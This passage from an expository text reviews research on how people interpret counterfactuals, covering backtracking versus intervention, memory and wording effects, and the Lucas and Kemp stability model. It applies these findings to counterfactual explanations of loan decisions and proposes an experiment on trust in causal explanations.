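Asking about the effect first more than halved the number of people who backtracked. About half of the participants fitted neither theory, which suggests that many people work through such questions piece by piece instead of imagining one complete alternative world.

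Navarre, Quillien and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining order effects in counterfactual reasoning*, reanalysed these answers with a model in which people remember what they have already said. Each earlier answer has an estimated probability of about two thirds of becoming a fact about the imagined world. The researchers fitted the model to seven of the eight experimental conditions at a time and predicted the eighth. The average error score was 64.6 for backtracking with memory and 72.2 for interventions with memory. Without memory, the scores were 75.4 and 77.2, and random guessing scored 83.2.

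On their account, people always backtrack, though often only as far as a nearby unobserved cause. Suppose someone says that the prisoner would still have died if the rifleman had not shot. Someone else must then have fired, so the captain probably gave the order, and the rifleman must have failed to shoot for another reason, such as disobedience. This explanation changes only the rifleman's own noise term, so it gives the same answer as an intervention. Backtracking and intervention can therefore be hard to tell apart from behaviour, and the better fit on one set of abstract machines is not enough to establish which one people use.

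Lucas and Kemp (2015), in *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning*, allow for both readings. In their example, someone cooks bacon, the smoke sets off an alarm, and the alarm disturbs the neighbours. If the alarm had been silent, would there still have been bacon? If someone had disabled the alarm, yes. If one had merely noticed that it was silent, perhaps not. Their model gives each noise term a new distribution,

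> P(U* | U) = s × (1 if U* = U, otherwise 0) + (1 − s) × P(U*)

where s, the *stability*, is the chance that the term simply keeps its actual value. This is a backtracking conditional that mixes the actual circumstances with freshly drawn ones. In the example, there is bacon on 90 per cent of days and it sets off the alarm nine times in ten. With s = 0, observing a silent alarm lowers the probability of bacon to 0.09 / 0.19, or about 47 per cent. Lucas and Kemp report that the model matched people's judgments better than its rivals in six new experiments and four by Rips.

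Other details of a question also affect how people interpret it. Rips and Edwards found less backtracking when they said that a component had "failed" than when they said it had "not operated", presumably because a failure suggests a fault in the component itself. In a conference paper, Rips and a co-author report that people would break a link that works only sometimes to keep earlier events as they were, but avoided breaking one that always works. Dehghani, Iliev and Kaufmann (2012) add that people change a cause partly because they need to explain how the imagined situation came about.

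| | Favours backtracking | Favours leaving the causes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "had not operated" | "had failed" |
| First question | about a cause | about an effect |
| Causal link | always works | sometimes works |
| Imagined change | someone observes it | someone brings it about |

### A sentence with more than one meaning

The standard phrase in explanations, "had your savings been 30,000", gives few of these cues. One reader may conclude that a deposit is enough, which is correct for the bank's formula. Another may think that people with such savings usually earn more, and wait for a raise that the formula doesn't require.

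The opposite mistake is more harmful. An applicant who treats the salary in a backtracking explanation as a target, and expects the savings to change as a result, may be refused again.

Applicants may also be more likely to backtrack if a bank clerk first asks how they might have come to earn more than if the clerk goes straight to the loan decision. This is an extrapolation from experiments on machines with four components, since none of these backtracking experiments used explanations of a predictor. Still, a bank can remove much of the ambiguity by describing the change itself: "if your employer raised your salary to 85,000 and you went on saving as you do now, we would approve the loan".

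### Untested trust in causal explanations

None of these experiments compared ordinary closest-input counterfactuals with ones that agree with a causal model. No well-known study seems to have compared their effects on understanding, correct action or trust. The experiments on "because" can't substitute for such a study, since both of their explanations describe the same feature of the same case.

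A direct test could use the loan example. Some participants would read that a salary of 100,000 is enough, which is the closest approved input when only the salary changes. Others would read that 85,000 is enough if they keep saving as before. After participants chose what to do, the researchers would use the savings equation to calculate whether the bank would approve the loan and how much unnecessary effort people made. A further group could be allowed to save only 20 per cent of a raise while their explanation still assumed 30 per cent, so a salary of 85,000 would not be enough. The researchers could measure this group's trust in the explanation to see whether people notice that it depends on an assumption.

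Until someone runs such a test, both kinds of explanation risk misplaced trust. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) warns that correlation-based explanations may make users think they have causal insight when they don't, and Tešić and Hahn's experiments support this. The 2026 paper also stresses that causal methods rest on substantial assumptions, such as those about hidden common causes and the form of the equations, which are often hard to satisfy in deep learning. A bank that advertises its explanations as causal could gain trust that those assumptions don't justify.

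Tešić and Hahn's warning would not solve this second problem, because a compliant explanation makes a claim about causes. A suitable warning would have to state the assumption, for example that the applicant would save 3,000 of a 10,000 raise. Celar and Byrne's results give some reason to think this could work for loans, since applicants know their own saving habits and people noticed errors in a familiar domain. A patient looking at a counterfactual brain scan, like the people with the chemical app, has no knowledge of their own to check it against.
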